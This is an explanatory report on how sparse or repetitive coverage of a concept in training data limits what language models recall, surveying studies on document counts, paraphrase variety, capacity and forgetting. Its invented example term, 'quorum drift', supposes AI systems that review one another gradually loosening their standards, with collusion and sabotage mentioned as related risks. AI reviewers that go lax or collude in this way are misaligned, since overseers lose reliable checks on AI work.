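# How thin public explanations of a concept limit what language models know about it

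## What thin coverage is and how a model learns from text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Almost everything it knows about the world comes from the text its developers trained it on: web pages, books, scientific papers, code and, increasingly, writing by other models. This works very well for photosynthesis, because thousands of people have explained it to children, gardeners and biochemists. Many other ideas have only one blog post explaining them and a few passing mentions elsewhere. This report is about what models know about such ideas.

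What a language model knows depends on coverage, meaning how many documents explain a fact or concept, in how many independent wordings, how deeply and how correctly. Coverage is thin when it falls short in any of these ways, and it can be good in one and very poor in another.

Suppose that in March 2024 a forum user called harrowgate writes a post introducing the term *quorum drift*. (The term and the whole scenario are invented.) The post defines quorum drift in one sentence as the gradual loosening of standards among AI systems that review one another's work, until their agreement no longer shows that the work is good. It then gives a short example. Over the next year, twenty other pages, mostly glossaries and newsletters, copy the definition word for word. None of them copies the example or mentions harrowgate, and nobody writes anything else on the subject. There are now twenty-one pages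 about quorum drift, which sounds like decent coverage for a niche term.

### From text to parameters

Before a model can process that post, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare name often takes several. Vocabularies are large, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest model.

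The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion of them. Given a string of tokens, the function returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a well-trained model gives "Berlin" a high probability and "tractor" almost none.

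Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and its only task is predicting the next token of a huge body of text, the corpus. The training program takes a passage from the corpus and looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. It turns that probability into a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(next token | tokens so far)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. At 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 1 it is zero. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch of text.

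Training on sentences about Berlin slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make such sentences more probable. Any knowledge the model has of Berlin is a by-product of many such adjustments. The procedure doesn't create an entry for Germany with a field for its capital.

The nudges have to be small because the same parameters serve every subject, and a change big enough to make the model memorize one sentence would damage its predictions for countless others. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 steps of pretraining, each covering about 34 million tokens, for 15.1 trillion tokens in all. The definition of quorum drift is about thirty tokens long, so it makes up roughly one millionth of the text used to adjust the parameters in any step that includes it. If all twenty-one pages went into the corpus once each, evenly spaced, about 21,000 steps and 700 billion tokens of other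 text would separate one appearance from the next, and each of those steps would adjust the same parameters to suit other sentences.

An exposure is one occurrence of a given fact, in any wording, in the text a model trains on. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes how each exposure makes the fact's words slightly more probable and how training between exposures reverses some of that gain. The model can produce the fact only once the gains have accumulated faster than they fade.

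For any string of tokens, we can count what followed it each time it appeared in the training data and turn the counts into shares. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses these shares to trace a model's behaviour back to its data. A model that minimised its loss perfectly would output these same shares. After "Quorum drift is the", all twenty-one pages continue with "gradual". So for this concept, pretraining teaches the model to repeat one sentence word for word. Understanding the idea would lower the loss only if it helped the model predict other text about quorum drift, and the only other text is harrowgate's one example. In contrast, the corpus has thousands of passages about photosynthesis that continue in thousands of ways, and predicting them all well takes something closer to a grasp of the subject.

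Pretraining produces a program that continues text, which is not yet a program that answers questions. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it demonstrations of good answers, or they let it attempt tasks, score the results and adjust the parameters in favour of the attempts that scored well. (The K2-Horizon team put a "mid-training" stage in between, with the same next-token task on more carefully chosen text.)

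According to *K2-Horizon*, most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. *Tracing LLM Behavior* cites evidence that common post-training methods mainly make a useful output more likely on the first try. Post-training data also concentrates on broad skills. For the largest K2-Horizon model, these were search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, including knowing when to abstain. Such data is unlikely to include a demonstration about quorum drift, so any knowledge the model has of the term almost certainly comes from pretraining.

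A closed-book question tests what a model has learned, because the model must answer from its parameters, without search or supplied text. The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student who has to memorise the material before the exam. Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which can change the answer a user gets but doesn't change the parameters. For a thinly covered concept, the search finds the same few pages that the corpus drew on.

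### The long tail

Quorum drift is one of many thinly covered concepts. In a large text, the frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k^a, with the exponent a close to 1. This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. In the Brown Corpus, a sample of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times and the second most common word, "of", occurs 36,411 times, a little over half as often.

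Facts and concepts on the web follow a roughly similar curve. In a hypothetical list of a million concepts, the most popular one appears in a million documents.

| Rank of the concept | Documents if a = 1 | Documents if a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | about 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 250 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 |

With a = 1, the top thousand concepts, or 0.1 percent of the list, account for 52 percent of all appearances. About 900,000 concepts appear in ten documents or fewer, and together they account for 16 percent. The many facts and concepts that each appear rarely in a corpus are called the long tail. A slightly steeper curve makes these concepts much rarer. At a = 1.2, the concept at rank 100,000 appears in one document instead of ten.

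With twenty-one pages, quorum drift would rank about 48,000th on this list, ahead of 95 percent of the concepts. That rank greatly overstates its coverage, because one person wrote one sentence about it and the rest is copied. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) treat rarity as necessary but not sufficient for long-tail knowledge, and note that researchers have no single agreed definition of the term. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its pretraining data, also reports that a fact's frequency does not by itself determine when a model learns or forgets it.

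### Four ways for coverage to be thin

The simplest form of thin coverage is a small number of documents. Even this is harder to count than it looks, because developers filter the web pages they collect before training on them. The K2-Horizon team removed duplicate documents across its whole web collection, sorted 7.75 billion web documents into five tiers of quality, and used the ratings to build selected subsets for training. If several of the twenty copies are the same newsletter on different sites, deduplication would leave one. Glossaries that contain the sentence among hundreds of other entries are different documents, so most of them would probably remain. A quality filter might remove harrowgate's post, which contains the only example anyone wrote. Twenty-one pages on the web could therefore mean twenty-one exposures per pass through the corpus, or five, or none.

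A concept can also appear in many documents that mostly repeat the same wording. Each copy of a definition gives the model another exposure to it but no new information. If twenty people instead explained quorum drift in their own words, one might start from the reviewing systems, another from the faulty work that slips through, and a third from the manager who trusts a unanimous vote. The same number of pages would then link the term to many more of the phrasings someone might later use to ask about it.

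Mentions without explanation are more misleading. Suppose another five hundred pages listed "collusion, sabotage and quorum drift" among the risks of using AI systems to check AI systems, without explaining the terms. A model could learn from these lists that quorum drift is bad, that it has to do with AI oversight, and that it is mentioned alongside collusion. It could then write a fluent paragraph with the term in it, but the lists would not have taught it what quorum drift is. Anyone who measured coverage by counting the pages with the term on them would find 521 and wrongly conclude that the concept was well covered.

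Thin coverage also gives errors more influence. "Quorum" normally means the minimum number of members who must be present for a vote, so a hasty newsletter writer might report that quorum drift happens when too few systems take part in a review. If the concept were famous, thousands of correct explanations would outnumber this mistake. But if the twenty pages had copied the newsletter instead of the forum post, the mistake would outnumber the correct explanation twenty to one. The loss would not correct for this, because it measures how well the model's predictions match the text, not whether the text is true.

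These shortages need different fixes. Showing the model the same sentence a hundred more times might make up for too few exposures, but it would do little about too little variety in wording, and it would do harm if the sentence is wrong.

### Facts, definitions and concepts

"Knowing about quorum drift" can itself mean several things, and they call for different tests.

Only one page records that harrowgate coined the term. A model that did not retain this fact cannot work it out by reasoning, because nothing else implies it.

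A model needs only the memorized wording to recite the definition. If it completes "Quorum drift is the" with the copied sentence, that sentence is stored in its parameters, and the counts above suggest that twenty-one identical copies train exactly this kind of recitation. The completion is little evidence of what else the model can do.

Using the concept means applying it to a case that the definition does not mention. Suppose three AI systems review code written by a fourth, and they reject 12 of every 100 changes in January but only 3 in June. Whether this is quorum drift depends on whether the code has improved. If human inspectors find 12 faulty changes in every 100 in both months, the reviewers have become less strict together and the term applies. If the faults have fallen to 3 in 100, the code has improved and the reviewers may be as strict as before. A model that recites the definition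 perfectly might still answer "yes" in both cases because rejections went down, while a person who has never heard the term might see the difference immediately.

Some cases are harder to classify, such as when one of the three reviewers grows lax while the other two keep catching the faults. The definition of quorum drift refers to a loosening among the systems and to their agreement, which does not really settle whether this case counts. A textbook or an old argument would settle it for an established concept, but there is no such source to consult for quorum drift.

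This makes it hard to guess whether thin coverage limits a model's knowledge of concepts more or less than its knowledge of isolated facts. The effect on concepts may be smaller because a model can reason from related ideas. The parts of harrowgate's definition (reviewing, standards, agreement as evidence) are all well covered themselves, so a capable model that retained the one sentence could perhaps reason its way through the January and June figures, whereas it could never work out a username that way. But the effect may be larger because there is more to know about a concept than about a fact, including its borderline cases, its consequences, and the similar concepts it is easily mistaken for. Where the definition does not imply these, someone has to have written them down.

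## How recall depends on the number of documents

Researchers have measured the number of documents far better than any other part of coverage. Counting them still took some ingenuity, because nobody can read hundreds of billions of words and mark every page that answers a given question.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023; first circulated in 2022) used a shortcut to count the documents relevant to a question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the pages that mention both Dante and Florence, because such pages often say how the two are connected. They found these "relevant documents" with an entity linker, a program that spots names in text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same man. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on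 128 processor cores.

The shortcut overcounts the documents that state a fact. The team read one relevant document for each of 300 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Of these documents, 33 percent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something useful. The rest contained the right names but nothing else useful. A fact with 1,000 documents counted as relevant may therefore have only about 330 that state it.

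### From ten documents to ten thousand

The number of relevant documents still predicts recall well. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters and a public training corpus, on closed-book trivia questions. The largest model correctly answered about 25 percent of questions that had 10 relevant documents in the corpus, and more than 55 percent of those that had 10,000.

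Recall rises by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. If the rise is even, adding 90 documents about a fact that has 10 improves recall about as much as adding 9,000 about a fact that has 1,000, so each new document helps more when a fact has few.

A document counts as relevant to a question only if it contains both the name in the question and the name in the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The number of pages that mention only one of the two names also correlated with accuracy, but not among questions whose two names occurred together in fewer than five documents. Because both names are required, the question of who coined quorum drift has one relevant document, however many pages mention the term.

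Kandpal and colleagues checked whether obscure questions are simply harder by measuring how well people answered Natural Questions, another standard set, when given the necessary background text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers suspect that rare facts make for simpler questions and shorter articles to search. The test only measured reading comprehension, so rare facts may still be harder to memorise for some other reason, such as unusual names.

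They also retrained a model to test whether the number of documents causes the difference in accuracy. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. Then they chose 100 questions at each level of coverage, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained the model again on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. It barely changed on the questions that had lost few, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly either. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, so it was slightly worse in general. This general decline is unlikely to account for the whole drop.

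The pattern also holds during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, compared six snapshots of the open model OLMo and found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the model recalled it. The relationship appeared early and grew stronger with further training.

### More text and larger models

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that a bigger corpus would help much. They ranked the trivia questions by number of relevant documents in five separately collected corpora, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean the same order). Because facts that are rare in one corpus are also rare in the others, another web crawl mostly adds pages about things that are already well covered. Going by the BLOOM curve, a corpus five times as large would raise accuracy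 by about seven points.

Larger models recall more. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend to estimate how large a model would need to be to match human accuracy. Their paper gives the size as one quadrillion parameters (10^15) in the introduction but more than one quintillion (10^18), a thousand times as many, in the body. Neither estimate is reliable now, because the trend came from one family of models, none larger than 176 billion parameters, and later tests found that frontier models store most Wikipedia facts.

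At about the same time, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic about size, finding in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that larger models improved almost entirely on questions about popular subjects. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from a database of facts, and used the monthly page views of each subject's Wikipedia article to estimate how often the web discusses it. Accuracy rose with popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 percent, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 percent.

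Kandpal and colleagues found that large models did better than small ones on rare facts, so the two teams disagree, probably in part about what counts as rare. The facts in TriviaQA were notable enough for someone to write quiz questions about them, whereas PopQA includes database entries that hardly anyone looks up. Some PopQA answers can also be guessed, since a person's name can suggest their country, so some of those 15 to 19 percent may reflect guessing rather than knowledge.

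Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and size alone explained 91 percent of the variance in accuracy. Between September 2023 and June 2026, models of a given size improved quickly at reasoning but did not answer measurably more of the questions. Li's explanation is that a fact such as a founding year cannot be worked out from anything else, so a model has to use some of its capacity to store it, even with better training methods.

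### A formula for size and coverage

These studies mostly look at size and coverage separately. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) put both into one equation in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, such as voter turnout, malaria prevention and mini-grid electrification. References make good test facts because each one has a definite title, authors, year and journal that a program can look up.

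The program was SourceVerify, a commercial service that searches scholarly catalogues for each reference and compares it field by field with the records it finds. Matching fields raised the score and contradicted fields lowered it, with the title and identifier counting most. A language model then scored the reference's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0. The reference's quality is the product of the two scores, ranging from 0 for an irrelevant or invented reference to 1 for a perfect one.

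Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked its reliability. SourceVerify agreed with human raters on 94.4 percent of 301 ratings and never passed a fabricated reference as real. Its 17 mistakes were all real papers that it failed to confirm, and in each case the model's reference was partly wrong. SourceVerify evaluated 8,913 references in all.

The team fitted the equation to 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token:

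quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic listed in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. It is a proxy for how much the training data contains about the topic. The coefficient α = 1.48 sets how much model size matters, β = 0.46 sets how much the number of works matters, and γ = −5.19 is a fixed offset. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

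Smith and colleagues never state the unit of P, but only billions make sense. If P were the raw number of parameters, the equation would give even a one-billion-parameter model a quality above 0.999 on every topic, while the real model averaged 0.08.

Another example is a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1,200,000 works. The logarithm of 405 is 2.61, which contributes 3.86 when multiplied by 1.48. The logarithm of 1,200,000 is 6.08, which contributes 2.80. Adding the two contributions and subtracting 5.19 gives 1.47, and σ(1.47) is 0.81. The rarest topic in the study, school dropout prevention in rural areas, has 32 works, and the same steps give 0.35.

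| Parameters | 32 works (rural dropout prevention) | 10,283 works (voter turnout) | 1,200,000 works (climate change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

A tenfold increase in works adds 0.46 inside the equation's brackets, and doubling the parameters adds almost the same (0.45). So a model has to be about twice as large to do as well on a topic with a tenth of the literature. According to the equation, quality reaches 0.5 at about 800 works for a model with 405 billion parameters, about 220,000 for one with 70 billion, and over 200 million for one with 8 billion. The largest topic in the study, energy, has only 8.6 million works.

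Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the topic with 32 works to a quality of 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding can't explain the gap because it changes the result by only a couple of trillion. Changing α alone by its standard error of 0.09 in either direction moves the estimate from 33 trillion down to 18 trillion or up to 65 trillion, so the data allow about as much precision as "tens of trillions".

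The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. The equation gives 0.91 and 0.56, but it was fitted without mixture-of-experts models like this one, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Coverage also mattered less for this model than these two topics suggest. Over all 24 topics, its quality averaged 0.85 and had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02). They attribute this to a ceiling, since a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to do better on popular topics. Across the 38 models, the median correlation was 0.55, and the correlation was positive for 37 of them.

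### Signal and noise

The form of the equation comes from a picture of how a network stores facts, in which each fact corresponds to a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are far more facts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for ten thousand dimensions and 0.001 for a million.

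When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up a little of every fact whose direction overlaps with it. This is the noise, and a larger model has less of it because it has more dimensions. The signal is the strength of the fact itself, which grows with the fact's frequency f in the training data. Smith and colleagues assume that it grows as a power of f, say f^b. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise:

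signal / noise = f^b × √N

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(signal / noise) = b log f + ½ log N

If the number of usable dimensions grows as a power of the parameter count, and the frequency of a fact grows as a power of the number of works on its topic, this sum has the same form as the one inside σ. The data can't test these power laws separately because the fitted coefficients combine them. Smith and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve because quality has to stay between 0 and 1, not because the argument implies it. They describe the theory as motivation for the equation rather than a derivation of it.

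Each later paper that cites a famous work repeats its title and authors, so the work's signal should be strong. The theory therefore predicts that small models will recall only famous works, while larger ones will also recall obscure ones. The team looked up the citation counts of the references that ten dense models had recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 806 for the version with 405 billion, and 589 for a fine-tuned variant of the larger version. Across the ten models, the median fell by a little more than half with each tenfold increase in size.

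Where recall is lowest, models fill in a template instead of recalling. Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years.

### What the number of works leaves out

Model size alone explains 42 percent of the variance, and adding the number of works raises this to 60 percent. The equation predicts the same scores for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but Llama averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 (with its reasoning mode off) averaged 0.05. The training data and the training method must therefore matter a good deal, though nobody outside the companies can see the data. Smith and colleagues also state that their study is observational, since they compared finished models and could not change how often a topic appeared in a model's training data.

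A bigger problem is that S counts works on a topic, not repetitions of a fact. A model that knows only the ten most famous papers on climate change can get a perfect score on that topic, but on rural dropout prevention, ten relevant references are almost a third of everything the catalogue lists. If the model names a famous paper about school dropout in general, it loses points for relevance even though the paper is real and every detail is right. The low scores on rare topics therefore partly reflect how few papers there are to name, and they don't measure how well a model remembers any one of them. The citation counts are better evidence of that because each count belongs to a single paper.

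An experiment with known frequencies suggests how much difference this makes. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text, made some people appear much more often than others, and trained models of several sizes on the mixture. For each model, they looked for the frequency below which it no longer recalled people reliably. Making the model ten times larger lowered that threshold about fourteenfold. In the equation from Smith and colleagues, the same increase in size makes up for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer works. The two studies measured different things in different ways, but one would expect such a gap if most new works on a topic add new facts instead of repeating old ones. In that case, repeating a single fact has a much stronger effect than β = 0.46 suggests.

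### Counting exposures exactly

Several teams have avoided the counting problem by inventing facts. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks, and had a language model write 200 to 300 short texts about each one. They added these texts to the pretraining data of a 360-million-parameter model and varied how often each fact appeared. On four-option questions in English, accuracy rose from 34 percent for facts the model had never seen to 96 percent for the most frequent ones. Most of the rise came within the first 300 exposures, and accuracy had nearly levelled off by about 1,000.

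BLOOM-176B, which is almost 500 times as large, scored only a little over 55 percent with 10,000 relevant documents. BLOOM had no answer options to choose from, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Gaber and colleagues also suggest that document counts from natural text are too high, because a page can mention a subject without stating the fact. The check by Kandpal and colleagues supports this, since only a third of their relevant documents contained enough to answer the question.

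In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data and chose at random which texts appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences in memory between the groups can't come from some texts being easier than others. Models with 8 billion parameters showed signs of memory after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. With the same number of copies, models remembered texts less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer remembered them, which fits the forgetting between exposures that Chang and colleagues described.

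Sometimes even many exposures are not enough for a model to learn a fact. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues mixed 320,000 biographies into web text and trained a model of only 70 million parameters until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. When the biographies made up a fifth of the training text, the model recalled almost none of them. Accuracy began to climb once they made up more than about 30 percent. The researchers compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, because its capacity is limited and training uses it where it lowers the loss most. The model doesn't learn a fact that comes up too rarely compared with everything else it could be learning.

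This gives each fact something like a threshold, which is consistent with the smooth curves in the other studies because an average over thousands of facts with different thresholds is smooth. Gu and colleagues also found signs of such thresholds in real models. In three families of open models, the minimum popularity a PopQA subject needed for a model to answer reliably generally fell as the models grew.

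Adding documents after pretraining may not teach a model much about a rare subject either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) followed models through continued pretraining, in which a pretrained model trains further on new documents. The models learned new facts about frequently mentioned places but later lost them. They learned very little about rarely mentioned places, and nothing about some of them.

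These results don't establish how many documents are enough. In runs the size of Gaber and colleagues', 1,000 exposures amount to one for every seven million tokens. At that density, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need about two million exposures, whereas the twenty-one pages on quorum drift provide one for every 700 billion tokens. A frontier model would surely need far fewer than two million, because larger models need fewer repetitions. The controlled experiments here stop at 8 billion parameters and about 500 billion tokens, so they don't show how many fewer.

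## How the variety of wordings decides whether a fact can be used

A language model may see a fact a thousand times in the same sentence or in a thousand different sentences. It may learn to complete the text equally well in both cases, yet be able to answer questions about the fact only when the wording varied.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people. A program gave each person a unique name and picked a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. The employer determined the sixth attribute, the city where the person works. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, "spent her early years in Princeton, NJ" and "had a professional role at Meta Platforms". Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters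 from scratch on only these biographies.

The researchers then trained the model further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. By then the model had read everyone's biography and seen the question-and-answer format, but it had never seen a question about anyone in the test half, so it had to get those answers from the biographies.

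In the simplest version, each person had one biography with the sentences in a standard order, and the model read each biography about 540 times. The model could then predict the attributes in the biographies with over 99 percent accuracy, but it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, had the same problem.

The other versions changed only the biographies. The total amount of training stayed the same, so with five biographies per person, each one appeared about a fifth as often.

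| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

Adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40 percent, so even a change of language helped.

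### What the model connects a fact to

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze each trained model and trained a simple classifier to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state at various points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could name the employer in only about 2 percent of cases, hardly better than guessing, until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy rose to almost 100 percent. With five shuffled wordings, its accuracy was almost 100 percent as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

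So the first model had learned that a text containing this name, this birth date, Princeton, MIT and communications continues with Meta, rather than that Anya works at Meta. That was enough to minimise the loss, because those words always came first. A question contains only the name, and the model had not learned to get the employer from the name alone. When the order and wording vary, the name is the only thing that always comes before the employer, so training connects the two. Using the full name in every sentence instead of "she" also helped, raising the classifier's early accuracy on employers to over 50 percent even with one biography in the standard order.

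This probably also explains why shuffling a single biography hurt performance. In the standard order, the birth date always came right after the name, and the model answered 33 percent of the questions about birth dates but did poorly on most others. After one shuffle, the birth date came first for only about a sixth of the people. Each person still had just one biography in one order, so the model could still predict every attribute from the sentences before it. Before the first attribute, the classifier now identified the birth month in 26 percent of cases, down from 100 percent. It would score about 24 percent if it could identify the month only when the birth date came next and guessed otherwise.

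### How well-covered people help

Few people have five biographies in real life, and most concepts don't have five good explanations. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five shuffled wordings each, while the original people kept their one shuffled biography. They trained the model on questions about the celebrities only, then asked it about the original people. Adding the celebrities raised accuracy on these questions from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, and from 10.0 to 76.3 percent with more natural biographies written by a language model.

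The extra text has to be of a similar kind. Adding Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies improved the model's English, but the model still struggled to answer the questions. Celebrity biographies also helped less when their format differed from everyone else's, for example when they were shuffled and the others were in the standard order.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. The researchers trained small models on similar biographies and found that the models learned in three phases. A model first learned which cities, employers and so on were common. Its accuracy then plateaued before it began to learn about individuals. During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer belongs. When the researchers gave a new model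 the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Frequently mentioned people apparently help the model build a recall mechanism that also works for rarely mentioned ones. A model trained on the whole web presumably developed such a mechanism early in its training, so quorum drift would already benefit from it.

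The kind of sentence matters as well as the wording. In *Physics of Language Models*, mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining let the model answer 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports a similar effect with 300 facts that appeared in training only as statements. The test asked for them in a list format that the training text never used. When all other facts were also statements, the model produced none of the 300. When 5 percent of the facts in the training set appeared as requests instead, it produced 38 percent of the 300, and at 20 percent it produced 74 percent. When 5 percent were paraphrased as further statements, it produced only 0.3 percent of the 300.

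The web has many glossaries and pages that answer the question "What is X?" A model can learn from the definitions of other terms how to turn a definition into an answer, so it should answer questions about quorum drift more easily than questions about Anya's employer in the first experiment.

### How much a model can store

Models can also store only a limited amount of factual information. Another part of the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures this capacity in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a fact has n equally likely values, specifying the true one takes log₂ n bits.

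In the invented biographies, a birth date can fall in any of 200 years, 12 months and 28 days. That makes 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. A university chosen from 300 takes about 8 bits. The city where a person works takes none, because it follows from the employer. A person's attributes take about 47 bits in total, however many words the biography uses.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on such data and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter, and much less when most of the training text was junk. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 124 million parameters could store the attributes of about five million people. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which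 Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

A large model can store hundreds of billions of bits, so it would have plenty of room for the definition of quorum drift. The definition is about thirty tokens long and would take only about 540 bits to store, even if every token were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 250,000.

### Why a rare fact may never accumulate

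A model with room for a fact may still fail to keep it. Chang and colleagues added 120 invented passages, one of them about the fortieth government of Mars, to the pretraining data of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In two versions of the experiment, each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps. One version repeated the exact text, and the other used a new paraphrase each time. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to certain phrases from the passage. They tested these phrases in the original sentences, in reworded sentences, and in sentences that combined several facts from the passage.

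The probability jumped after each exposure and then declined. Chang and colleagues describe the forgetting as a power law, although they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. On that line, a model loses as much of its gain between step 10 and step 100 as between step 100 and step 1,000, so forgetting slows over time.

Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, even when the test sentences were reworded. The model also forgot the copies faster, so both ended up at about the same level. For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, the rate of forgetting on the original sentences was 0.25 with copies and 0.21 with paraphrases. But late in pretraining, the rates for reworded sentences were equal, and copies lasted slightly longer for sentences that combined facts.

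If the line continues downwards, the gain eventually falls to zero. Chang and colleagues suggest that this creates a "learnability threshold". When a fact comes up again before its gain has disappeared, the next gain adds to what is left. If the gap is longer, the model starts from scratch every time, and longer training at the same frequency doesn't help. They estimate the threshold by extending the line well past the thousand or so steps they observed, and warn that the true threshold may be different. The copies of the quorum drift definition would be about 21,000 steps apart, far outside the range they measured.

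Steps may also be the wrong unit for measuring forgetting. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, trained language models to act as a search index. Given a query such as "nyt connections", the model produces a code for the web page that users want. They found that forgetting depended on the sum of the learning rates over all the steps after an exposure. The learning rate sets how much the parameters change at each step, and it is usually low at the end of training, so the model is more likely to remember what it sees late. In one round of training, the model ranked the right page first for 45 percent of randomly chosen query-page pairs that it saw in the final phase, and for 30 percent of those it saw earlier. For pairs chosen by popularity, there was almost no difference. Whether a model remembers a rare fact may therefore depend partly on when the fact comes up in training.

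Gu and colleagues have another explanation for why a model may never learn a rare fact, based on their comparison of training to packing a knapsack. Suppose a fact makes up a share f of the training text. Using one bit of capacity on it lowers the average loss by about f. The model could use the same bit to predict ordinary web text a little better. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants, one more bit lowers it by αA/M^(α+1). Storing the fact is worthwhile only if

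f > αA / M^(α+1)

The formula leaves out the small share of the text that isn't from the web. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so using another bit of capacity there gains less, and rarer facts become worth storing. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text. With that value, a tenfold increase in M should lower the threshold about nineteenfold, which is reasonably close to the fourteenfold drop they measured.

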